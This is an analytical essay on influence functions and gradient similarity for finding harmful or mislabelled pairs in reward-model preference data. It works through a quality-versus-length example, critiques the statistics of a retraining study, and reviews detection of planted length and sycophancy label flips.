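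Gradient similarity differs from the full score only in using $g_{val}$ itself instead of $x = H^{-1}g_{val}$. The two scores rank the pairs identically if $x$ and $g_{val}$ point the same way, as they would if the training loss had the same curvature in every direction. Both scores require a gradient for every training pair, so dropping the Hessian saves only the computation needed to find $x$.

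### Quality and length: a worked example

A reward model with only two parameters is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose its score for an answer is $a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}$, and training has settled on values for the weights $a$ and $b$. The Hessian of the training loss at that point is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The ones on the diagonal mean that the loss curves equally sharply along each weight. The 0.8 off the diagonal means that better answers in the training data also tend to be longer, so raising $b$ changes the margins in much the same way as raising $a$. A preference for length would explain the labels almost as well as a preference for quality.

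To make the example easier to follow, we reverse the sign of each gradient so that it points in the direction the weights move. Reversing both gradients leaves the scores unchanged. The validation direction is (1, 0), so raising $a$ lowers the validation loss and a small change in $b$ makes no difference. Pair A moves the weights by (0.5, 0) because its chosen answer is better than the rejected one and equally long. Pair B moves them by (0.5, 1) because its chosen answer is better by the same amount and also much longer.

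Gradient similarity gives A a score of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 = 0.5 and B a score of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. B's push towards length doesn't affect its score because the validation direction has a zero for length.

The influence score needs the inverse Hessian. To invert a two-by-two matrix, swap the diagonal entries, reverse the signs of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant, here 1 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36:

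$$H^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 \\ -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this by (1, 0) gives $x$ = (2.78, −2.22). The second entry is negative, so a push towards length now lowers a pair's score, even though the validation gradient has no length component. Pair A gets 2.78 × 0.5 = 1.39. Pair B gets 2.78 × 0.5 − 2.22 × 1 = −0.83.

B's score is negative because the influence score includes how $a$ and $b$ readjust to fit the rest of the training data. Extra weight on B at first raises both $a$ and $b$. This makes the margins on the other training pairs too large for their labels, so training shrinks them again. Quality and length are nearly interchangeable in those pairs, so lowering $a$ corrects the margins almost as well as lowering $b$. Since B keeps pushing $b$ up, training lowers $a$. Once $a$ and $b$ settle, they have changed by −0.83 and +1.67 per unit of extra weight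 on B, compared with +1.39 and −1.11 for the same extra weight on A.

Gradient similarity still correctly predicts that the first step raises $a$. With gradient descent on the whole dataset at a learning rate of 0.1, B's net effect on $a$ stays positive for 19 steps and turns negative at the twentieth. Damping also turns B's influence score positive if it adds more than 0.6 to the diagonal of $H$.

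B's label is correct, since its chosen answer really is better. The pair is harmful only because the dataset already confuses length with quality, and if the 0.8 were zero, B would score 0.5 on both measures. A third pair, C, whose chosen answer is better and much shorter, helps to separate the two features and gets the highest influence score:

| Pair | Push on (quality, length) | Dot product | Cosine | Influence score |
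|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: better, equally long | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 | +1.39 |
| B: better, much longer | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.83 |
| C: better, much shorter | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 0.45 | +3.61 |

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a study of spurious correlations in preference data, includes a similar calculation for a log-linear model with 20 parameters. For a model that small, a computer can solve the linear system involving the Hessian exactly, without damping. For a neural network and a language model, the study uses an approximation because their losses may curve downwards in some directions.

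### When does the Hessian change the ranking?

The Hessian of a real reward model is far larger than the two-by-two matrix in the two-feature example, so it has to be approximated, and the approximation may miss the confusion between features. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes this problem in a model that handles images and text, with about 600 million parameters in the part used for scoring. One of the paper's curvature estimates was the average of $g_i g_i^\top$, the same matrix that DataInf starts from. The cosine between $x$ and the original test gradient was 0.987, an angle of about 9 degrees, compared with 39 degrees in the two-feature example. The influence score was therefore close to a rescaled gradient similarity. Conjugate gradient on the raw Hessian was no better, because the scores depended heavily on how many iterations it ran.

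This cosine is a quick check on any influence score because it needs only one calculation for the whole dataset. The Hessian could still matter when the cosine is near 1, because most training gradients in a large model are almost at right angles to the validation gradient. For those pairs, a turn of 9 degrees could change the sign of the score.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether curvature helps in practice. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For the test items that only the original model got right, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the construction or fact. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue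 correction, did best on all four grammatical constructions, and a method called TrackStar did best on facts. The test used pretraining sentences and measured whether a score finds relevant text, which is easier to define than whether a preference pair harms a reward model.

In a retraining experiment on preference pairs, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found that gradient similarity was better at picking out helpful pairs and influence scores were possibly better at picking out harmful ones. They speculate that helpful pairs lie in flat regions, where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity, and harmful pairs lie where the loss curves more. This can't be quite right as stated, because the formula uses the same Hessian, averaged over the training data, for every pair. Pairs can differ only in whether their gradients point in directions where the loss curves sharply or gently. A large gradient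 also doesn't imply strong curvature. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) points out that a pair's gradient with respect to the margin is largest when the model gives the recorded label a probability near zero, while its curvature peaks when that probability is about one half. The pairs that contradict the model most therefore have large gradients with respect to the margin but add little curvature through it. The two-feature example suggests another explanation, that some pairs do harm through features that are confounded with quality in the dataset, and only the Hessian captures that confounding.

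### TracIn and LESS

Gradient similarity can also be derived from a single training step instead of an optimum. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach in a method called TracIn. One step of gradient descent on example $k$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_k$, so the validation loss falls by about $\eta\, g_{val}^\top g_k$. TracIn adds up these predicted falls over all the steps that used the example. In practice, it computes them only at a few saved checkpoints to avoid replaying the whole run. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the predicted and actual loss changes per step had a correlation of 0.978.

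TracIn divides the drop in loss during a completed training run among the training examples, while an influence function predicts the result of a different run, such as one with an example removed. Removing one of two identical examples may change almost nothing, so each gets a low influence score. TracIn credits both because both moved the parameters.

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapts TracIn to choose instruction-tuning examples for a particular task. It replaces the raw training gradient with the step that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would take, and it uses the cosine instead of the dot product. Adam scales each parameter's step separately, which can correct for parameters whose gradients differ in size but not for two features that are correlated in the data. In the two-feature example, Adam's scaling would multiply the dot products of A and B by the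 same number.

### Dot product or cosine?

The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. The validation gradient is the same for every pair, so dividing by its length doesn't change the ranking, but dividing by the length of the training gradient can. Neither division changes the sign of a score, so a filter that removes every pair with a negative score removes the same pairs whether it uses the cosine or the dot product, but one that removes the worst 10% may remove different pairs.

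Xia and colleagues switched from dot products to cosines because dot products were biased towards short answers. Instruction tuning averages the loss over an answer's tokens, and the token gradients of a long answer tend to partly cancel, which makes its overall gradient smaller. The examples selected with dot products were on average less than a fifth as long as randomly chosen ones, and models trained on them did about as well as models trained on a random selection. Cosines raised scores on three benchmarks by 3 to 4 points over dot products. A reward model usually computes its score from a single position at the end of the answer, so this bias should not carry over. DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so its gradients may well grow with answer length.

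For a preference pair, the cosine cancels the weight $w_k$, which is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. A pair with a margin of −5 can then get as extreme a score as one with a margin of 5, although its weight is about 150 times as large. The cosine therefore predicts the effect of removing a pair less well than the dot product does. But it can still expose a wrong label that the model has memorised, even though the dot product for that pair is close to zero.

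Gradient length can itself be evidence of a wrong label. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes the gradients of noisy examples as unusually large and opposite in direction to normal ones. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in an image dataset and ranked the examples by squared gradient length, which is the dot product of a gradient with itself. More than 80% of the changed labels were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half when they used influence functions. Cosine similarity could not have ranked the examples this way, because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1.

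Differences in gradient length can also make similarity scores misleading. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) warns that a few outliers with large gradients can dominate the dot products. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length but ran into a different problem. When they searched for the sources of facts, 22% of the top results were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date. They attribute this to the normalisation, which makes a single mention count for more in a very short text. In *TRAK*'s (2023) experiments, a cosine version of TracIn generally performed no differently from the original.

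*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, February 2026) provides the clearest result in favour of the cosine on noisy data. Its method chooses mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. A language model attempts each problem several times, a judge marks the answers right or wrong, and the marks determine the gradient. The researchers replaced the marks with coin flips for half of the problems, then kept the quarter of the problems whose gradients had the highest cosine with the gradient from a small trusted set.

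At the start of training, 17.8% of the selected problems were corrupted, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. By step 100 this rose to 29.9%, so the filter became less accurate as the model changed, even though it rescored the problems every ten steps. Average accuracy on the held-out competition problems was 44.4%, compared with 37.2% with random selection. When Yang and colleagues used the dot product instead, it separated clean from corrupted problems less clearly, and the trained model did worse.

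GradAlign deals with reinforcement-learning data, where the noise differs from that in preference pairs. A coin-flip reward produces a gradient with no consistent direction. If that gradient is long, its dot product with the validation gradient can be large by chance, and cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing by the length. A swapped preference label instead reverses the gradient and usually lengthens it, and both changes push the dot product towards a large negative value. Cosine similarity discards the change in length, so it could do worse than the dot product at detecting swapped labels.

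### Does gradient similarity track content or format?

Xia and colleagues say that their method "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples that exercise the right reasoning skills. Kim, Jung and colleagues tested that interpretation in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026). It is hard to test because particular tasks usually come in particular formats. Knowledge benchmarks tend to be multiple choice, for example, so a score that matched only the format would still seem to match the knowledge.

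They separated the two by rewriting each of five benchmarks, which covered trivia, reading comprehension, arithmetic, science and code, in seven answer formats, giving 35 datasets. The formats fell into three classes: two-way judgements such as true or false, choices among four options, and JSON, a structured data format. They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer for 64 questions from each dataset, then averaged the cosine similarity between gradients for each pair of datasets. They corrected this average for how much the gradients varied within each dataset.

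Two different benchmarks in the same format class had a cosine near 0.4. The same benchmark in two format classes had a cosine near 0, about the same as datasets that shared neither task nor format. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining to the finished chat model. The correction raises the figures, so the raw cosines were lower than 0.4.

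Kim and colleagues also classified the examples that LESS had selected. When the target was a multiple-choice test, answers consisting of an option letter were 3.7 times as common among the selected examples as in the full pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common when the target called for it, and short answers were 1.9 times as common when the target had short answers. The researchers don't dispute that LESS improved benchmark scores, since practice in the right format often helps, but they object to treating a high similarity score as evidence that an example and the target share a skill.

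The test used ordinary fine-tuning examples, and many of the answers were a single word or letter, which leaves little content for the gradient to reflect, so applying the result to preference pairs is an inference. If both answers in a pair are plain paragraphs of similar length, the format's contribution to the gradient should mostly cancel. If one is a bulleted list and the other a paragraph, or one is three times as long, it will not cancel and could outweigh the difference in quality. If the chosen answers in the validation set are mostly bulleted, gradient similarity would give high scores to training pairs in which the bulleted answer was chosen, and the filter would strengthen a formatting bias.

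Balancing the validation set, so that the longer or more heavily formatted answer wins half the time, should remove most of that effect. In the two-feature example, however, a validation direction of (1, 0) already represents a balanced set, and gradient similarity still gives pair B a score of 0.5. Balance keeps the filter from rewarding length but doesn't make it reject pairs that teach the model to prefer length. A partial exception occurs when the reward model already overrates long answers, because it then misranks more of the validation pairs in which the short answer won, and those pairs get larger weights in the average. If that shifted the validation direction to (1, −0.6), B's gradient similarity would fall to −0.1.

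## What happens to accuracy when low-scoring pairs are removed?

The obvious way to test an influence score is to delete the pairs with the worst scores, retrain the reward model and see whether accuracy improves. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did this in July 2025 and compared the results with filtering by gradient similarity and removing pairs at random. They later presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop on learning from unreliable data. Filtering by influence raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance in their test. Deleting the pairs with the best scores had a much larger effect on accuracy.

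### Reddit summaries without the posts

The data came from TL;DR, the comparisons that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) published with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Labellers compared two summaries of a Reddit post (not a news article, as Fein and Aranguiz-Dias describe it) and chose the one that better conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. The labels are fairly good for preference data. On a sample, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

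Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had very little computing power, so they reduced the data in two ways. They dropped every pair in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens, which left about 8,500 pairs. The full training split has 92,858 pairs, according to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024). They also removed the posts, so the reward model received only the summaries.

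The experiment discards the posts, so the reward model compares summaries without the text they summarize. A clumsy but accurate summary should beat a fluent but inaccurate one, but without the post there is no way to tell which is accurate, so the model can't learn from a correct label on such a pair. The filter may delete these pairs as well as mislabeled ones, in which case the experiment doesn't test only how well the filter finds wrong labels.

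Without the posts, the model has to rely on cues such as fluency and length. Length may be especially noticeable here, because every remaining pair has at least one summary of 24 tokens or fewer, while the median in the full dataset is about 30. These cues seem to predict preferences fairly well. The graph of accuracy after removing harmful pairs runs from 62 to 70%, whereas a one-billion-parameter reward model that Huang and colleagues trained on the whole dataset, including the posts, scored 62.8% on the validation split. This comparison is loose because the test pairs differ.

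Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a LLaMA-3.2-1B reward model with rank-8 LoRA for three epochs in batches of 124 pairs, or about 200 updates. They drew 100 validation pairs at random from the dataset's validation split and kept other pairs from that split for testing. They computed influence scores with conjugate gradient and averaged each training pair's scores over the 100 validation pairs. They then deleted a fixed share of the training set, retrained from the original checkpoint with the same settings, and measured pairwise accuracy on 1,000 test pairs.

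Huang and colleagues report that the summaries in the training split come from 47 pairings of models and other sources, while those in the validation split come from 241. A filter that scores training pairs against the validation split could therefore raise test accuracy just by making the training data more like that split, even if it found no wrong labels.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also write, incorrectly, that nobody had yet applied influence functions to data curation for language models. Xia and colleagues used an influence-based score to choose instruction-tuning data in 2024, and *PRISM* (2026), a paper on another selection method, cites their work as an example of influence-based selection. The score Xia and colleagues used leaves out the Hessian, but Min and colleagues used a score with curvature on preference data for reward models in 2025, the same year as Fein and Aranguiz-Dias.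 In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues computed the influence of each crowdworker's contributions to a language dataset and retrained without them, though their model was a logistic regression on averaged word vectors. The narrower claim that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias were the first to improve a reward model by filtering its data with conjugate-gradient scores may well be right.

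### What retraining showed

Deleting the 10% of pairs with the worst influence scores raised accuracy by 1.5 points over training on all the data, the largest gain at any level of removal. Deleting 15% left accuracy about the same as with the full dataset, or very slightly better. Gradient similarity did no better than random removal at picking out harmful pairs.

As expected, removing the highest-scoring pairs lowered accuracy. It fell to chance without the top 30% by gradient similarity and to about 56% without the top 30% by influence.

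Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also compared the two rankings and found that they largely matched on the worst pairs, but their lists of the best pairs overlapped hardly more than random lists would.

Matching full training with 15% less data is a modest result, because random removal should nearly achieve it too. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy. At that rate, removing a random 15% would lower accuracy by about a quarter of a point, which is too small for a test on 1,000 pairs to detect. A 1.5-point gain would take 2.6 times as much data at the same rate, so it seems rather large for deleting 850 pairs.

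### Could 1,000 test pairs show a gain of 1.5 points?

A model that gets 65% of 1,000 test pairs right has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 1000}$, or 1.5 points, so its 95% interval is about ±3 points. The difference between two accuracies measured on separate sets of that size has a standard error of 2.1 points. A 1.5-point gain from filtering therefore has a 95% interval of −2.7 to +5.7 points. If filtering had no effect, a difference of at least 1.5 points in either direction would still appear nearly half the time.

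Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many test questions an experiment needs. For a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, it comes to

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{v}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question. If each model gets its own test pairs, $v$ is the sum of two variances, about 0.45 at an accuracy of 65%. Detecting 1.5 points then takes nearly 16,000 test pairs per model. It would take about 17,000 if accuracy were close to 50%, where the variance is largest.

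A paired test needs far fewer. Both models judge the same pairs, and those that both get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the difference between them. Some test pairs are hard for any model, and an unpaired test counts that shared difficulty as noise. In a paired test, $v$ is approximately the share of test pairs that exactly one of the two models gets right:

| Pairs that only one model gets right | Standard error of the gain with 1,000 pairs | Pairs needed to detect 1.5 points |
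|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 points | 1,700 |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 3,500 |
| 20% | 1.4 points | 7,000 |
| 45% (unrelated models) | 2.1 points | 15,700 |

A gain of 1.5 points on 1,000 pairs means that the filtered model got 15 more pairs right than the unfiltered model. The gain is just significant at the 5% level if the filtered model corrected 36 of the unfiltered model's errors and made 21 new ones, but not if it corrected 58 and made 43. The two models started from the same checkpoint and shared 90% of their training data, so they may have disagreed on few pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias give separate intervals for each model but not these counts, which anyone with the saved predictions could easily compute.

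Even a significant paired test would show only that these two trained models differ, not that filtering caused the difference, because changing the random seed also changes a model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models with four seeds. For the one-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.2 points for overall accuracy, but it ranged from 0.5 to 3.1 points on the 16 individual validation batches, with a median of about 1.5. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report no repeated runs. If accuracy on their test set had a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, they would need about seven runs with filtering and seven without to reliably detect a gain of 1.5 points.

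The 1.5-point gain is for whichever removal level did best on the test set, and the graph's axis marks six levels, from 5 to 30%. If filtering had no effect and the accuracy of each of six retrained models varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the six would still beat the true accuracy by 1.3 points on average.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias acknowledge that influence's gain over full training is not significant, but say that influence beats the other two methods when each removes 10% of the pairs. They report no test of this claim. For an unpaired comparison to reach significance, influence would have to lead random removal by about 4.2 points, which would put random removal 2.7 points below full training. Under the scaling rule, removing a random 10% should lower accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so a gap that large would reflect noise in the experiment more than the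 merits of influence.

The true gain is probably positive but below 1.5 points. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, cleaned HH-RLHF with a different score, which measures whether showing the model a similar pair as an example makes the recorded label more or less likely. They corrected or deleted the flagged pairs, retrained with DPO, and gained 0.5 to 0.6 points of accuracy on a test set of 8,552 pairs. The method and data are different, but a gain of that size is also consistent with Wu's noise experiments.

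The results for the best pairs are much more reliable. A fall from about 65% to 50% is roughly seven standard errors, even in an unpaired test. The gap between 50% for gradient similarity and 56% for influence is 2.7 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Different random seeds could still explain some of that gap.

### Why does removing helpful pairs do so much more?

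Deleting good pairs hurt far more than deleting bad pairs helped, whichever score was used to rank them. The shape of the loss partly explains this. An influence score is a linear estimate from the current parameters, but the loss curves upwards, so it lies above that estimate in both directions. For example, if the linear estimate is a change of 0.10 in validation loss and the curvature adds 0.04, deleting good pairs raises the loss by 0.14, while deleting bad pairs lowers it by only 0.06.

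Koh and colleagues tested influence scores in logistic regression by retraining models without selected groups of training examples. They built up to 1,700 groups per dataset, each with 0.25 to 25% of the data. The scores ranked the groups well but generally underestimated how much the model would change. The exception was groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss, where the actual improvement was not reliably larger than predicted.

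Neither a curved loss nor the smaller training set explains why accuracy fell all the way to chance. About 5,950 pairs remained after the deletion, and by the scaling rule, training on a random 5,950 would have lowered accuracy by only about 0.6 points. A simple count may explain the drop. Suppose the reward model relies on one cue, such as which summary is longer, and the cue agrees with the label in 65% of pairs. Of the 8,500 training pairs, 5,525 support the cue and 2,975 contradict it. The model learns to follow the cue and gets about 65% of test pairs right.

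If training stops before the model has fully learnt the cue, the validation gradient still pushes the model towards it, so gradient similarity gives its best scores to the pairs that support the cue. Deleting the top 30% removes 2,550 of these pairs, leaving 2,975 that support the cue and 2,975 that oppose it. The cue no longer predicts which response is preferred, so a model trained on the remaining pairs performs at chance. Each deleted pair may have been quite ordinary, but deleting so many that support the cue leaves too few to outweigh those that oppose it.

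The same arithmetic explains why deleting the worst pairs has so little effect. Removing 850 pairs that contradict the cue raises the share of pairs that support it from 65% to 72%. The model already followed the cue on every pair, so it ranks the test pairs as before and its accuracy does not change. Only the margins grow, from 0.62 to 0.96 if the model fits the new proportions. If the cue is length, the filter has made the model more confident in a length bias without changing its pairwise accuracy.

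Real reward models combine many cues, so their accuracy can be 56%, whereas a single cue would allow only 65%, 50% or 35%. Length is a guess at the cue involved, but a reasonable one for these data. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small improvements to summaries. When the improved version was shorter, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

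An opposing gradient is also weak evidence that a label is wrong. During DPO training on HH-RLHF, Song and colleagues found that gradients opposed the model's overall update for 56.7% of pairs with confirmed errors and 37.0% of clean pairs. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, only about 15% of the pairs with opposing gradients would be mislabeled. A filter based on gradient direction alone would mostly delete good data, which may be why gradient similarity did no better than random removal.

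### Is influence really better at finding harmful pairs?

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias conclude that gradient similarity is better at finding helpful pairs and influence is "possibly" better at finding harmful ones. The formulas don't explain this difference. Both scores are linear in the training pair's gradient, so reversing the gradient reverses the sign of both scores, and neither formula treats helpful pairs differently from harmful ones. Any such difference must come from the data, errors in computing the scores, or retraining.

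They speculate that the difference comes from curvature, with helpful pairs in flat regions of the loss and harmful pairs in regions where it curves more. They add that gradient similarity can show that a harmful pair is a poor match for a validation pair, but not whether the mismatch is surprising or just noise.

The paper's rankings count against the explanation that the inverse Hessian matters most for the worst pairs and hardly at all for helpful ones. If that were true, influence functions and gradient similarity would choose nearly the same helpful pairs. Instead, their lists of best pairs were almost unrelated, and their lists of worst pairs were similar.

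That agreement also makes it hard to see how influence could outperform gradient similarity at removing harmful pairs. Suppose the two lists of 850 worst pairs have 600 in common. Each retrained model then sees 250 pairs that the other doesn't, about 3% of its training data, and any effect of the filtering method on the accuracy gap has to come from those pairs. By the scaling rule, 250 ordinary pairs change accuracy by about 0.05 points, so the pairs that differ would have to be extraordinarily harmful to produce a gap of 1.5 points. Chance is a simpler explanation, and the statistics are easily consistent with it.

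The difference at the helpful end is probably real, and gradient length is one possible explanation. A long gradient raises a pair's score under both methods, but the inverse Hessian in influence functions shrinks gradients in directions where the loss curves sharply, which tend to be the directions in which many pairs have large gradients. Gradient similarity doesn't do this, so its top 30% would contain the pairs with the largest gradients in the directions the whole dataset shares. Without those pairs, a model that trains for only 200 updates might barely learn.

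Another explanation is that influence and gradient similarity give high scores to different kinds of helpful pair. In the worked example of quality and length, the pair whose better answer was much shorter had the highest influence score, while all three pairs had the same gradient similarity. If pairs that go against the common cue tend to have higher influence scores, deleting the top 30% by influence removes fewer of the pairs that support the cue. Suppose a fifth of the 2,550 deleted pairs had contradicted the cue. That would leave 3,485 pairs supporting it and 2,465 against, so the cue would still hold in 59% of the remaining pairs and the model could still learn it, though more weakly.

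Errors in the influence scores would have a similar effect. The solver drew a new batch of 20 training pairs at every step, so the influence ranking is partly noise, and deleting a partly random list of the "best" pairs does less damage. The noise probably disturbs the helpful end of the ranking more than the harmful end, because the helpful scores are closer together. A pair's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. If the model has learnt a cue with a margin of 0.5, that probability is 0.38 for pairs that support the cue and 0.62 for pairs that contradict it, so the scores of the supporting pairs spread out less.

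Small errors will reorder pairs with similar scores but leave the outliers in place, which fits the strong agreement about the worst pairs and the lack of agreement about the best. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) found a similar imbalance in fine-tuning data for reasoning, where most of the outliers were among the examples it predicted to be most harmful. Its method combines each example's average score with its average rank to keep validation questions with very large scores from dominating. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias averaged the raw scores, so a few of their 100 validation pairs may have determined much of the ranking.

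The counting argument seems the most convincing of these explanations for the fall to chance, since it needs only a 65% baseline and a 30% deletion to arrive at 50%. Noise in the solver and the different choice of pairs could each explain the milder fall to 56%, and the published results don't distinguish between them.

### Experiments that would decide

The most useful experiment would be to delete only the pairs on which the two scores disagree. One set of models would train without the pairs that rank among the worst only by influence, and another without those that rank among the worst only by gradient similarity. Both sets would keep the pairs that rank among the worst by both scores, since these can't contribute to a difference between the methods. With seven or more seeds for each condition and a paired test, this would show whether influence has any real advantage at finding harmful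 pairs.

The other explanations make predictions that differ enough to test:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion leaves the opposite cue in the majority | Delete the top 40% by gradient similarity instead of 30% | Accuracy falls well below 50% |
| Long gradients dominate the dot product | Rank the pairs by cosine | Deleting the top 30% does much less damage |
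| The solver is too noisy | Compute the influence scores twice with different random batches | The two rankings disagree about the best pairs |
| Influence prefers pairs that go against the common cue | Count how often the longer summary wins in each list of best pairs | It wins less often in influence's list |

Deleting 40% of the pairs is the test that best distinguishes the two explanations. If the model fell to chance because it had lost the information it needed, deleting more pairs would leave it at chance. If the counting argument is right, 2,125 of the remaining pairs would support the cue and 2,975 would contradict it, so the model would learn the cue backwards and score about 35%.

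Deleting pairs in small steps would show how much the effect of removing one pair depends on which others remain. Each pair is scored as if all the others stay in the dataset. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) uses "joint influence" to mean that a group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' separate effects, and "masking" to mean that an example belongs to the most influential group but its own score is too low to rank among the top individual examples. Two near-duplicate pairs with the same wrong label can mask each other because, if only one is deleted, the other still teaches the reward model the same error.

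*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proposes deleting the most influential example, then refitting the model and rescoring the remaining examples before each further deletion. It proves that this finds the right two examples in some cases of linear regression where a single ranking fails. Refitting after every deletion would be too slow for reward models, but an experimenter could delete 2% of the pairs five times, with fresh scores each time, and compare the result with deleting 10% at once.

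None of this would take much compute, since each run is only about 200 updates of a small model. Putting the posts back would take more, because the texts would be many times longer, but it matters most for anyone who wants to use the method. A filter could then no longer improve accuracy by deleting correctly labelled pairs whose labels make sense only with the post, so any remaining improvement would be better evidence that it had removed bad labels.

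## Do the scores find wrong labels, and should those pairs be deleted or corrected?

A small change in accuracy after retraining is weak evidence about whether the deleted pairs had wrong labels. A more direct test is to plant errors in a dataset and see how many get bad scores. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails, trained a logistic regression spam filter on them, and simulated a person checking the emails in order of influence and correcting any flipped label. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going in random order or starting with the emails the model fitted worst. They scored each email by its influence on its own loss, so they needed no trusted validation set.

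Preference pairs are harder, because nothing in two chat answers gives away a wrong label as reliably as certain words give away spam.

### Planted errors in preference data

Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs at a time from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped some labels to imitate a biased labeller. For length bias, they made the longer answer the winner in a fifth of the pairs, which changed 6.56% of all labels, or 984 pairs. For sycophancy, two language models rated how sycophantic every answer was from 1 to 5, and the researchers flipped pairs in which the chosen answer was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points. That changed 4.17% of the labels, about 626 pairs.

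They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each corrupted dataset and computed compressed DataInf scores against validation pairs that opposed the bias. The length experiment used 2,629 pairs in which the shorter answer had won, and the sycophancy experiment used 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic answer had won.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly picked planted flip ranks as more suspicious than a randomly picked unaltered pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For each planted flip, precision is the share of planted flips among all pairs from the most suspicious down to that one, and average precision is the mean of those shares. A random ranking would get about 0.066 for length and 0.042 for sycophancy, which are the shares of flips in the data.

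| Detector | Length: AUC | Length: average precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Low confidence in the recorded label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy (how undecided the model is) | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance from validation pairs | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
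| Distance to nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |

Influence clearly beat the four baselines, but the comparison favours it because its score uses validation pairs that show which bias to look for. Confidence and entropy don't use that information. Even a simple rule that flags every pair where the longer answer won would catch all the planted length flips, since the chosen answer is always longer in those pairs. The rule's AUC would be roughly 0.64 to 0.69, depending on how often the shorter answer won in the original training pairs, and that already beats the four baselines. Influence adds something beyond length, but it is fairer to compare its AUC of 0.80 with that rule's AUC than with the baseline figure of 0.62.

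Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer was more helpful, and flagged pairs where the model's choice differed from the recorded label. Compared with GPT-4o at the same false-positive rate, influence functions detected 5 percentage points more of the length flips and 15 points more of the sycophancy flips. Both language models date from 2024, so a current one would probably narrow or reverse the gap.

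Sycophancy may be harder to detect partly because the researchers flipped labels only on pairs whose answers had fairly similar sycophancy ratings, and because those ratings had a correlation of just 0.56 with those of two human raters.

### Why are most flagged pairs still correctly labelled?

Even with an AUC of 0.80, the detector raises too many false alarms to clean a dataset automatically, because unaltered pairs far outnumber planted flips. To catch 80% of the length flips, it also has to flag 33.6% of the unaltered pairs. The flagged set then contains 787 planted flips and about 4,700 unaltered pairs, so one flagged pair in seven is a planted flip. For sycophancy, the figure is one in sixteen.

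Some of the unaltered pairs were already mislabeled, so these figures understate how many errors the detector found. But even if a quarter of the unaltered pairs it flagged were mislabeled, nearly two-thirds of all the flagged pairs would have the right label.

An example can also score as harmful for reasons other than a wrong label. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), a similar test on images, shows the ten most harmful training examples for one misclassified image in each of two datasets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all ten had deliberately flipped labels. In a set of chest X-rays, only three did, and the rest included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. The paper calls three out of ten significant because only 20% of the labels were flipped, but ten randomly chosen X-rays would include at least three flipped labels about a third of the time.

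### What people found in the flagged pairs

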